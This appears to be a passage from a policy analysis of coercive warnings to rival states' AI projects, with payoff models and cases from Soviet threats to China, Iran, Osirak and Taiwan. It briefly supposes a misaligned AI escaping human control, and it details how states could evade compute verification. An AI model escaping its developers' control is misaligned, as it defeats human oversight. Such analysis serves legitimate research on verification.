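In the simplified version of Kurizaki's game, the recipient's invented losses are 40 if it stops its project and 100 in total if the sender attacks, whether or not it stopped first. If t is the chance of an attack when the recipient refuses and s is the chance when it complies, its expected loss is 100t from refusing and 40(1 − s) + 100s, or 40 + 60s, from complying. When t is 0.6 and s is 0.1, the recipient should stop, because it expects to lose 46 by complying and 60 by refusing. With t still at 0.6, it should refuse if s is above one-third.

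Now the sender moves missile submarines closer to show that it is serious. The recipient raises t to 0.8, but it also begins to suspect that the sender wants a war, so it raises s to 0.7. Its expected loss is now 82 if it complies and 80 if it refuses, so it refuses. The sender has lost a concession it was about to get, even though its threat has become more believable.

Steps that make a threat more convincing can make the promise of restraint less convincing, a problem *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma. A rival may therefore doubt even a sender who sincerely intends restraint.

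A rival may doubt that complying with a warning would end the pressure on it if the sender wants several things at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly because it believed that sanctions would continue until it also gave up apartheid. Beijing might ask whether stopping a training run would end American controls on chip exports, or whether Washington would find a new reason to keep them. The usual remedy is to tie each penalty to one demand, so that meeting the demand removes the penalty.

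An attack could also follow compliance because the sender may not control everyone who can attack. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after Israel had decided, for the time being, against air strikes of its own. Even a sender's own forces can attack after it has decided to stop them. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and then secured the city's surrender, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Malware already inside a lab's network could cause the same kind of accident if the sender had lost contact with it by the time the lab complied.

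Concessions can also incriminate the state that makes them. A lab that cancels a secret training run confirms that the run existed, and the sender may then want to know what else the lab is hiding. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government tried never to admit more about its weapons programmes than it thought its opponents knew. In 2003 the United States and Britain reduced Libya's fear of incriminating itself by privately sharing their intelligence, and Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme. An envoy who shows evidence about a lab therefore proves the accusation and also lets the recipient see that stopping would give away little.

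Libya's example later had the opposite effect. In 2011 the United States and Britain helped topple Qaddafi, and North Korea's state media said that Washington had persuaded Libya to disarm "and then swallowed it up by force". A government that expects its AI project to guarantee its security may think of Libya before it considers what the envoy has said.

A target can be more confident that complying will prevent an attack if compliance removes the thing under threat. If the sender threatens only to corrupt one training run, it has nothing left to corrupt once the lab cancels the run. A sender that threatens to bomb the electricity grid could still do so after the lab complies. Narrow threats of sabotage therefore give the target some assurance, though less if the lab keeps its chips and could restart within a week.

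Malware has a poor record as a tool of coercion when victims have no assurance that complying will help. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars per computer to unlock them. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Many correctly doubted that paying would get their files back.

### A survey of Americans

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this theory by surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US citizens in March 2018. Respondents took the role of policy advisers facing an imaginary Chinese demand.

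In the scenario, set in 2025, China tells the United States to recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts explain that the phrase means provoking US forces to push them out of the region.

The researchers randomly varied two details. Respondents read either that China had military superiority in the region or that the United States did. They also read that China had supposedly made a territorial deal with Vietnam in 2020 and had then either kept it or demanded more.

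Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge US forces if Washington refused the demand and how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in. They also chose a response on a four-point scale, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the average change, in points, that each fact produced.

| What respondents read | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
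|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger in the region | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese strength made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the theory predicts. Overall, it still made respondents more willing to give in, because it increased belief in the threat more than it reduced belief in the promise. A record of keeping deals made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and in the full model it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

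Cebul and colleagues warn that strength may not help every sender. The typical respondent gave China about even odds of carrying out its threat, so the threat could still become more convincing. Extra submarines would do little to convince a recipient that is already sure of an attack, but they may cause it to lose whatever faith it had in the sender's restraint.

The effects are modest. China's record with Vietnam accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people trusted its promise. The respondents were also members of the public who were asked about some islands, and officials might weigh the same facts differently when considering their country's most important AI project. Even so, the result gives an envoy from Beijing or Washington a reason to point to a promise that their own country has kept.

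### Moscow and Beijing in 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, on their border. Moscow wanted border talks, and Beijing resisted. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear weapons facilities. Nine days later American officials told the press that Moscow had reportedly raised a similar idea with its Warsaw Pact allies. The news reached China's leaders within a day, and they ordered a general mobilisation.

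Documents in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) show that Western officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. The State Department called it a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". France's foreign minister thought Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing reactions to a real plan, or both.

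On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and Zhou advised Mao to accept border negotiations. Five days later a leak to a London newspaper revived the threat to China's nuclear sites. Mao and Zhou compared Kosygin's visit to Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor. Zhou wrote to Moscow on 18 September, asking it to stop the nuclear threats. Moscow proposed a date for talks but did not mention the threats, and Mao and Zhou took the omission as a sign that war was close.

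China then prepared for talks and for an attack at the same time. It agreed to negotiate and dropped its demand that Moscow first recognise the old border treaties as unequal, which led CIA analysts to think Beijing had "flinched". It also expected the Soviets to attack on 1 October, China's national day. When they didn't, it expected an attack on about 20 October, when the talks were due to open. Most of the leadership left the capital. O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack* reports that Lin Biao, Mao's deputy, ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases. China also put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). No attack came, and the fear faded after a quiet winter.

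The Soviet threats therefore got China to negotiate without persuading it that negotiating was safe. A one-sentence assurance about the nuclear sites in Moscow's reply might have helped, though by then Mao and Zhou might have dismissed it as part of the trick. Leaving it out was dangerous for Moscow too, because a nuclear power that scatters its planes and puts its missiles on alert looks much like one preparing to strike.

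Moscow threatened China's nuclear programme to get talks about a border. An adviser who hears a threat against an AI lab should ask whether the sender wants the project stopped or is using the threat to get something else. If the sender wants something else, the country might be able to keep the project by conceding that instead.

China in 1969 was unusually prone to fear the worst. The Cultural Revolution had wrecked its diplomacy and left it with few sources of information abroad. Beijing is far better informed now, so it would probably react less strongly to an American warning than the 1969 case suggests. The case is a better guide to how a government reasons once it begins to suspect that diplomacy is cover for an attack.

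### Washington and Tehran in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's letter to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is the closest recent case to a private warning about a dangerous project. *Trump Sends Iran Letter Amid Military Threats* (Davenport, 2025) reports that an Emirati official delivered it to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, on 12 March 2025. Trump had already revealed on television that he had written to Khamenei, but the letter's text is still secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Trump offered talks on a new nuclear deal, set a two-month deadline, and warned of consequences if Iran refused and continued its programme. The White House had briefed Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the contents beforehand.

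Khamenei read the American offer as a pretext, calling it "a deception" meant only to create the impression that Iran refused to negotiate. Araghchi thought the letter was "more a threat" but said that Iran would consider the opportunities it claimed to offer, according to Reuters' *Iran says it will consider 'opportunities' as well as threats* (2025). Iran rejected direct negotiations but remained open to indirect ones.

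The United States and Iran held five rounds of Oman-mediated talks between 12 April and 23 May 2025 and planned a sixth for 15 June. On 13 June Israel attacked nuclear and military sites across Iran. Trump wrote that day that he had given Iran a 60-day ultimatum and that "Today is day 61", as L'Orient Today's *Trump urges Iran to continue negotiations* (2025) reports. On 21 June American bombers and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear facilities.

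The dates don't quite support Trump's count. If the two months began when the letter was delivered, they ended on 12 May, and the talks continued after that. Israel attacked 62 days after the first round of talks and 93 days after Araghchi received the letter. Axios had noted in March that outsiders weren't sure when the two months would start. One possible deadline therefore passed without punishment, and Iran could reasonably have concluded that the limit was flexible, or that continuing to talk satisfied it.

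Iranian officials expected an attack if the talks failed and had prepared for more than a week, but they did not expect one before the next round. They dismissed reports of an imminent strike as propaganda to win concessions, according to Al-Quds' *How Trump and Netanyahu Trapped Iran in a Systematic Deception Trap* (2025), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*. The attack came before the next round took place.

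Israel had signalled its intentions for a long time, yet it still achieved surprise by attacking while a diplomatic meeting was scheduled (To Vima, *In Twist, U.S. Diplomacy Served as Cover for Israeli Surprise Attack*). A state can therefore warn a rival that an attack is possible and still hide the day. This considerably weakens the argument that a state planning to attack would not give up surprise by warning its target.

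It is less clear whether the letter was a pretext from the start. Berman's *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran* cites an Israeli official who said that Trump's warnings to Israel not to attack were among the stories put out to fool Tehran. That is evidence of deception shortly before the strike, but it doesn't show that Trump was insincere in March, and five rounds of talks would be a laborious way to build a record of diplomacy. He may have wanted a deal, lost patience and then found the negotiations useful as cover. Iran also had to satisfy both the American and Israeli governments, and an American promise of restraint gave Iran little protection unless it also bound Israel.

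Much the same happened in February 2026. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) reports that American officials told Iran explicitly that strikes would follow without quick progress towards a deal. Its American and Israeli sources insisted that the talks were at first "not a complete ruse". After a third round on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister spoke of "substantial progress". Two days later the United States and Israel attacked and killed Khamenei, according to Davenport's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026). An official familiar with the negotiations told Davenport that Iran had been offering to pause enrichment and accept monitoring, but American officials said Iran had not been serious.

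The attacks made later assurances much harder to give. By 30 June 2025 Araghchi was saying that Iran would need to be sure the United States would not attack during negotiations. In March 2026 Iranian officials told mediators that Trump had tricked them twice and "we don't want to be fooled again", according to Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* (2026). The fighting stopped in April and the two governments signed a memorandum in June, but the 60 days of talks it provided for ended on 17 August without a final agreement. On 5 December Araghchi said that talks could resume once Iran was confident that Washington was serious (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

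Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that Iran still has nuclear material after the war. Iran has kept international inspectors away from the bombed sites since June 2025, and they are asking about vehicles at a tunnel complex where they believe Iran stores enriched uranium.

Chinese officials have presumably followed all this closely. If an American envoy told them to halt a training run and negotiate, they would know of two recent cases in which a state agreed to negotiate and was bombed between meetings. Because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, Beijing would have less reason to fear missiles, but it would have good reason to fear that Washington might use a pause and the accompanying talks to prepare a cyberattack.

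### An intruder in the network

A warned lab will search its network and may well find an intruder. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan explains why the intruder's purpose is hard to judge. States break into each other's networks to gather intelligence, sometimes only to learn what attacks they should defend against. But a serious cyberattack also requires access gained in advance, often long before any decision to use it. The two kinds of break-in look the same, and an intruder who came to read files can later send in code that destroys them. The state that finds the intruder therefore has good reason to treat the break-in as preparation for an attack.

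An intruder's location in the lab's systems gives some indication of whether they are spying or preparing an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies takes no more than an unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone. An intruder in the lab's messages is probably reading them, while one in the cooling system's controls has much less to read and is more likely to be preparing sabotage. Access to the model weights is the hardest to interpret, since a spy would want to copy them and a saboteur would want to corrupt them.

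The warning makes the recipient more likely to mistake routine spying for preparation for an attack, because it prompts a search for intrusions and also supplies a frightening explanation for whatever turns up. Any spyware found might have been there for two years without anyone looking for it. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the sender is preparing an attack, and that if it is, a search will find an intrusion with probability 0.95. If rivals spy on leading labs all the time, a search might find one with probability 0.8 even when no attack is coming, so the discovery should raise the estimate only to 0.23. An official who thinks that intrusions are rare, and puts the second probability at 0.1, would raise the estimate to 0.70.

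When the lab searches for the intruders and removes them, the sender loses its access to the project just after demanding that it stop, and can no longer tell whether the lab has complied. If the sender was also relying on that access for sabotage, it may be tempted to use it that way before losing it. A sender that wants its warning to work should probably expect to lose the access and decide beforehand how to check compliance without it.

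### What the recipient would do

A recipient that expects an attack can harden the lab, but the strongest protection, an underground data centre, would take far too long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. Within the few weeks a warning might allow, the lab could disconnect its power and cooling controls from outside networks, limit who can access the training code and ask for air defences. Most of these measures would slow the research, so the sender would get part of what it wanted.

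A rival that feared an attack could disperse its researchers more easily than its chips. China could scatter its leaders and planes in 1969, but the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so spreading them over distant sites slows the work. Researchers can leave in an afternoon, and a government that remembers Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 might move them first.

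The cheapest precaution is for the lab to store copies of its weights, code and data offline in several places. An attack on one site would then destroy chips and delay the work, but the lab would still have the model. However, a spy could steal any of the copies, so the lab has to weigh that risk against the risk of losing its work. A sender that learns of the copies may also decide that only destroying chips on a large scale would work.

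The recipient can also respond with a threat of its own. In the summer of 1969 Zhou said that China would answer a Soviet attack with a war that would "know no boundaries", and the remark reached Kissinger through a Pakistani air marshal. Doran's *Ultimate Deception* recounts that before June 2025 Iran threatened to strike American bases if Israel attacked, and that its officials talked of leaving the NPT and building a bomb. The Soviet Union did not attack China, though it had other reasons for restraint, and Iran's threats did not prevent an attack. Washington and Beijing could both make a more frightening counter-threat than Iran's. But the recipient would also need to assure the sender that it won't retaliate if the sender holds back, because a sender that expects retaliation whatever it does has less reason for restraint.

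Many of these precautions look to outsiders like the behaviour the sender fears. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumours of a fortified data centre could convince rivals that a state was about to gamble on superintelligence. That state may in fact be tempted to speed up its work or hide it. A recipient that only wants protection could reduce the danger by pausing the disputed run while it makes its backups, and by telling the envoy about both.

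## The warning as a reason to speed up and hide

A government may believe that the sender will attack if it refuses and hold back if it complies, and still refuse because it thinks finishing the project is worth the risk. Advisers may also favor refusal because they think the envoy is bluffing or expect an attack whatever the government does. A government that accepts the risk will want to finish sooner and make the lab harder to find, much as India hid its next test preparations after the American warning of 1995.

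### The argument for pressing on

The argument for speeding up and hiding the project depends on believing that the demand shows how much the project matters, that finishing first would end the danger, and that hidden work is harder to hit.

Suppose a government has been funding the lab as one of a dozen industrial projects. If a rival then implies that it would risk a war to stop this one, the head of government will wonder what the rival knows. But the warning is only evidence of what the rival fears, and the rival may be wrong. If the rival fears that the lab will lose control of its AI, and is right, the project is worth less to the government than the government thought. The warning should raise the government's opinion of the project only if the rival seems to understand the project and to fear its success.

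The belief that finishing first ends the danger comes from the idea that the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others and would no longer need to fear sabotage. Nuclear history gives this some support. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. States have also considered striking nuclear-armed rivals but have almost never done it. An exception was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a long way.

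However, the recipient has to survive until it finishes. Iran had come close enough to a bomb to have what analysts call a threshold capability, but *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that this failed to deter Israel and later the United States from major attacks. Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025, though wider conflict in the region could also help explain this. An AI lab would be worse off than Iran in one respect, because it has no equivalent of a test explosion to show the lab or its enemies that the dangerous period is over.

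Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. They argue that racing makes it more likely that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers', will escape human control. A recipient that speeds up its project because of a foreign threat may therefore be more likely to lose control of its own AI.

The evidence that hiding works is better. Fuhrmann reports that some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived the 1991 Gulf War undamaged, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site whose loss would set back the whole programme, whereas Iran later spread its work over many sites. But hiding usually slows the work, and a sender that discovers a hidden lab will probably assume the worst about it. Hiding also makes it harder for the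 recipient to back down, because it can't easily prove that it has stopped work at a site it denies having.

### Comply or continue

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs can outweigh a credible threat. Let *p* be the chance of an attack if the recipient refuses, *s* the chance that an attack stops the project, and *q* the chance of an attack even if the recipient complies. Finishing the project is worth *V*, complying is worth *W*, and an attack does damage *L*. Then

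value of continuing = (1 − *ps*)*V* − *pL*

value of complying = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*

The recipient finishes the project unless the sender attacks and succeeds, which has probability *ps*. It suffers the damage from any attack, successful or not. If it complies and the sender attacks anyway, it also loses the benefits of complying.

With invented values of *V* = 100, *W* = 50, *L* = 40, *p* = 0.8, *s* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, the recipient should comply. But suppose it can hide the lab by giving up 5 units of payoff, which reduces the chance that an attack would succeed to 0.2.

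| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue openly | (1 − 0.48) × 100 − 32 | 20 |
| Comply | 0.9 × 50 − 4 | 41 |
| Continue in hiding | (1 − 0.16) × 100 − 32 − 5 | 47 |

The recipient now presses on, although it still thinks an attack is 80% likely. The sender could try to change this decision in three ways. A perfectly credible promise of restraint would set *q* to zero and raise the value of complying to 50, which is only just enough. Making the threat more believable works only if *p* rises above 0.9. The sender could also make compliance more attractive, perhaps by pausing a similar project of its own, and raising *W* from 50 to 57 would be enough.

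The result also depends heavily on *V*. If finishing were worth 150, even continuing openly would yield 46, so the recipient would refuse whether or not it could hide the lab. An envoy who explains too vividly what superintelligence could do for its owner might persuade the recipient to build it. MIRI calls the calculation behind this kind of deterrence volatile because the stakes are immense and uncertain.

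The table leaves out perhaps the most tempting choice, promising to stop and continuing in secret. If the sender believed the promise, the chance of an attack might fall to 0.3. Continuing in secret would then be worth 94 − 12 − 5 = 77, far more than honest compliance. Unless the sender can check, a recipient that agrees to stop may have decided to speed up and hide.

The model makes hiding look better than it probably is, because it treats a hidden project as just as quick as an open one. If the delay reduced the value of finishing from 100 to 90, hiding under the original threat would be worth about 39, and the recipient should comply. Discovery could also make an attack more likely. The model has other limits:

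- Attacks often delay a project without ending it, so a single chance of "stopping" it is crude.
- If the sender's own labs keep working while the recipient's stand idle, *W* could be far below 50.
- A surviving project may still fail, or produce an AI that nobody can control.
- A government is not one person, and the lab, the army and the finance ministry would each choose a different *V*.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

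Iraq is the usual historical example of a state that reacted to force by working harder and hiding better. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad, known as Osirak or Osiraq, before it began operating.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, used new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to reconstruct what happened next. Her study described Iraq's earlier pursuit of a nuclear weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized", according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. After the attack, Saddam Hussein secretly set up a formal weapons programme and told his scientists to try several ways of enriching uranium. *Revisiting Osirak*, by Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that the attack triggered a covert programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical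 route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq's programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack, and grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he argued. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories and mask the heat they gave off.

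Scholars disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons programme before the attack. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. He thinks one Iraqi scientist who said the programme began with the attack was probably overstating the case, though he agrees that Saddam's commitment grew. The programme could have lacked direction even after Saddam gave the order, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

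They disagree more sharply about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett argues that it did, because losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and it still hadn't built a weapon by 1991. Reiter replies that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis expected 2, the French estimated 4 and the Israelis 8. Tamsett assumed 25. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they had noticed anything wrong. Reiter also thinks that Iraq would have lacked a working weapon in 1991 with or without the attack, because it hadn't solved other design problems.

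Reiter's argument about the reactor seems stronger. However, much of the evidence on the Iraqi programme comes from scientists' later recollections, and former colleagues and inspectors accuse one of those scientists, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating. The attack fairly clearly made Iraq spend more and hide more, but it is much less clear that it brought a bomb any closer. Fields describes the progress from 1981 to 1987 as fitful.

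A warning might well produce a milder reaction than the attack on Osirak did, because a government that has only been warned still has its project to bargain with. By the evening of 7 June, Iraq could not save its reactor by giving in, and Israel had not offered it the chance. Israel had pressed France and the United States to halt the construction. The closest it came to warning Iraq was in the spring of 1979, when its agents bombed the reactor's core in southern France before delivery. France and Iraq continued the project.

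Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the reaction depends on how advanced a programme is. A state with little infrastructure may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists whose careers depend on doing so. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are very few cases to test it on. If it carries over to AI, it is bad news for a sender in Washington or Beijing, because both countries have experienced researchers who would survive the loss of a data centre and know how to start again.

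### Taiwan from 1976 to 1988

Taiwan's case is a closer match for a private warning. The United States repeatedly told Taiwan's government in secret to stop its nuclear weapons project, and eventually succeeded. Burr (2007) published many of the American cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

| Year | What Washington found or suspected | How Taiwan responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A secret effort to obtain reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel | Promised to stop all reprocessing activities |
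| 1977 | Renewed contact with a foreign supplier, and research better suited to bombs than to power stations | Closed a laboratory and suspended its research reactor |
| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Denied any intention "whatsoever" to develop nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A secret plutonium plant | Shut the reactor for good and let American specialists dismantle the plant |

Privacy worked as its defenders say it should when Taiwan suspended the reactor in 1977. Taiwan's leaders attributed the suspension to routine maintenance, and only a few people at the nuclear institute knew this was a cover story. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, reported that the leaders had made an "honest, albeit reluctant" effort to comply. He also heard rumours of discontent among the nuclear scientists and advised Washington to strengthen the moderates.

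But Taiwan kept returning to the project. When Ambassador Unger raised enrichment in September 1978, Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, was more annoyed than Unger had ever seen him and complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Four months later, with the United States about to end its defence treaty with Taiwan, a senior official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others there opposed him. An American inspection that May found nothing suspicious.

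In the 1980s the work resumed on a larger scale. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book, says that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to develop the ability to produce weapons on three to six months' notice. Taiwan's military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack for about that long. Because the scientists didn't need to build a bomb in advance, they could rely on computer simulations and tests with ordinary explosives, and describe nearly everything as civilian research. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, David Albright, who co-wrote the book, tells Cheung that the cover stories were "unbelievably good".

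Washington got past them with the help of Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, who had become a CIA informant in 1984. The CIA brought him and his family to the United States in January 1988, the month Chiang died. American officials feared that General Hau might use the succession to seize power and order a bomb, and they pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Fifty trucks filled the plutonium plant with concrete to make it unusable.

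Taiwan complied because it depended on the United States, which was making the demand. Its conflict with China was as serious as ever, and it didn't fully trust the United States to protect it. But if it had refused, it could have lost fuel for its nuclear power stations, imports for its defence and civilian industries, and the support of its closest ally, which would have left it more exposed to China than it was without a bomb. The United States could impose these losses without using military force, and they made *L* in the calculation enormous.

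It also helped that American teams visited repeatedly and that an informant told Washington what the inspectors had missed. Burr adds that Taiwan's leaders could give way without worrying about public opinion because the state was then authoritarian. Even with these advantages, the United States took 12 years to succeed, and in that time Taiwan made at least three promises that were broken or doubtful. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Burr (2007) found little in the case to suggest that Washington would quickly succeed with Iran.

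A warning about an AI project would have to work within months, and neither Washington nor Beijing depends on the other the way Taiwan depended on the United States.

### What each side thinks the other wants

A recipient is more likely to press on if it thinks the sender wants it to lose. There is little direct evidence of how Chinese officials would interpret an American demand to stop. The Chinese experts who suspected containment were talking to a state-run newspaper about a public debate, and Beijing's dismissal of American calls to slow down was also public. Officials may be more or less suspicious in private.

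American controls on chip exports show how China has acted under pressure. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He attributed "a paucity of orders" for it to China's effort to build its own chip industry, though he thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the controls again that Monday, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

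If Bessent is right, China has responded to the controls by trying to depend less on American chips, even when it could buy some of them. That resembles speeding up more than complying. But export controls are only loosely comparable to a warning, which offers the target a way to avoid the penalty, because they take something away whatever the target does next. Bessent also has an interest in describing the controls as firm and China as behind, and he was guessing at the reason for the missing orders.

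The controls may make a later warning less effective. Taiwan gave in because it relied on American fuel and protection. A China that makes its own chips would have less to lose by defying Washington. While the Chinese industry lags, though, the United States keeps some leverage. An envoy could offer to relax the controls in return for a halt, which would give Beijing more reason to comply if it expected the relief to last.

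Many influential Americans have equated slowing down with losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The federal government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. Bessent argued in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

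An American president who held this view would probably treat a private Chinese demand to halt as confirmation that the United States was ahead, and would struggle to explain to Congress why the country should stop. But companies that want government support have a reason to talk this way, and officials' speeches only roughly indicate what those officials would do when an attack looked likely. In RAND's exercises, some players were willing to trade part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

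Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither defected. The table shows how one country ranks the possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

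If both countries are racing and one demands that the other stop alone, it is asking its rival to move from 2 to 0, the worst outcome in the game. If it offers to stop too, both would move from 2 to 3. A country that believes it is in this game will therefore see a one-sided demand as an attempt to win, even if the sender sincerely fears the technology. Under a mutual halt, each side would still be tempted to cheat to get the 4, so the halt would need inspections.

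Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the racing view, partly because a country's own choices influence whether its rival races. A recipient that speeds up after a warning gives the sender a reason to speed up too, and perhaps to attack earlier.

Trump and Xi showed in November that they can agree about AI without slowing it down. Bessent said they decided that humans must always be involved in major military decisions, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Such an agreement limits how a state uses its AI but, unlike a demand to stop a training run, it doesn't require either side to fall behind.

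### Can a lab hide and hurry at once?

A government that decides to press on still needs somewhere to hide the machines. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find AI sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, mainly because of the cooling equipment. Even in an ordinary building, then, a run of that size would draw at least 15 times the power at which satellites reliably find a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that it seems unlikely that any large data centre today hides its power lines underground.

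Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put such a project on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat in most waters. Repairs would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would produce one about every half hour, and many failures need a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable. A rich state could install large numbers of spares, but this would be very expensive and slow. Teague and colleagues think an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, is more likely. A data centre built to look like an aluminium smelter, for example, would have an innocent explanation for its power lines, because smelters also need a great deal of electricity.

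A lab could instead leave its data centre in plain view and hide what the chips are doing, though this may be getting harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a power meter outside the operator's control and finds that it could detect large training runs, because the chips work in a regular cycle that affects how much electricity they draw. An operator could defeat the meter by making the work extremely irregular, but in small-scale tests this took 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. At those rates, a three-month run would take about six to eleven months on the same chips. However, other work with a similar cycle also triggers the meter, and a foreign state would need access to the recipient's power supply to use the meter at all.

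Old chips are easier to hide than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only about 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know of more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A state might gather some of them in buildings too small for satellites to spot, although a training run spread across ten or more distant sites would be slow.

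The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines essential to producing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. A warned government that wants to double its computing power within months would have to order openly from suppliers that its rival is probably watching. American export controls make even that difficult for China.

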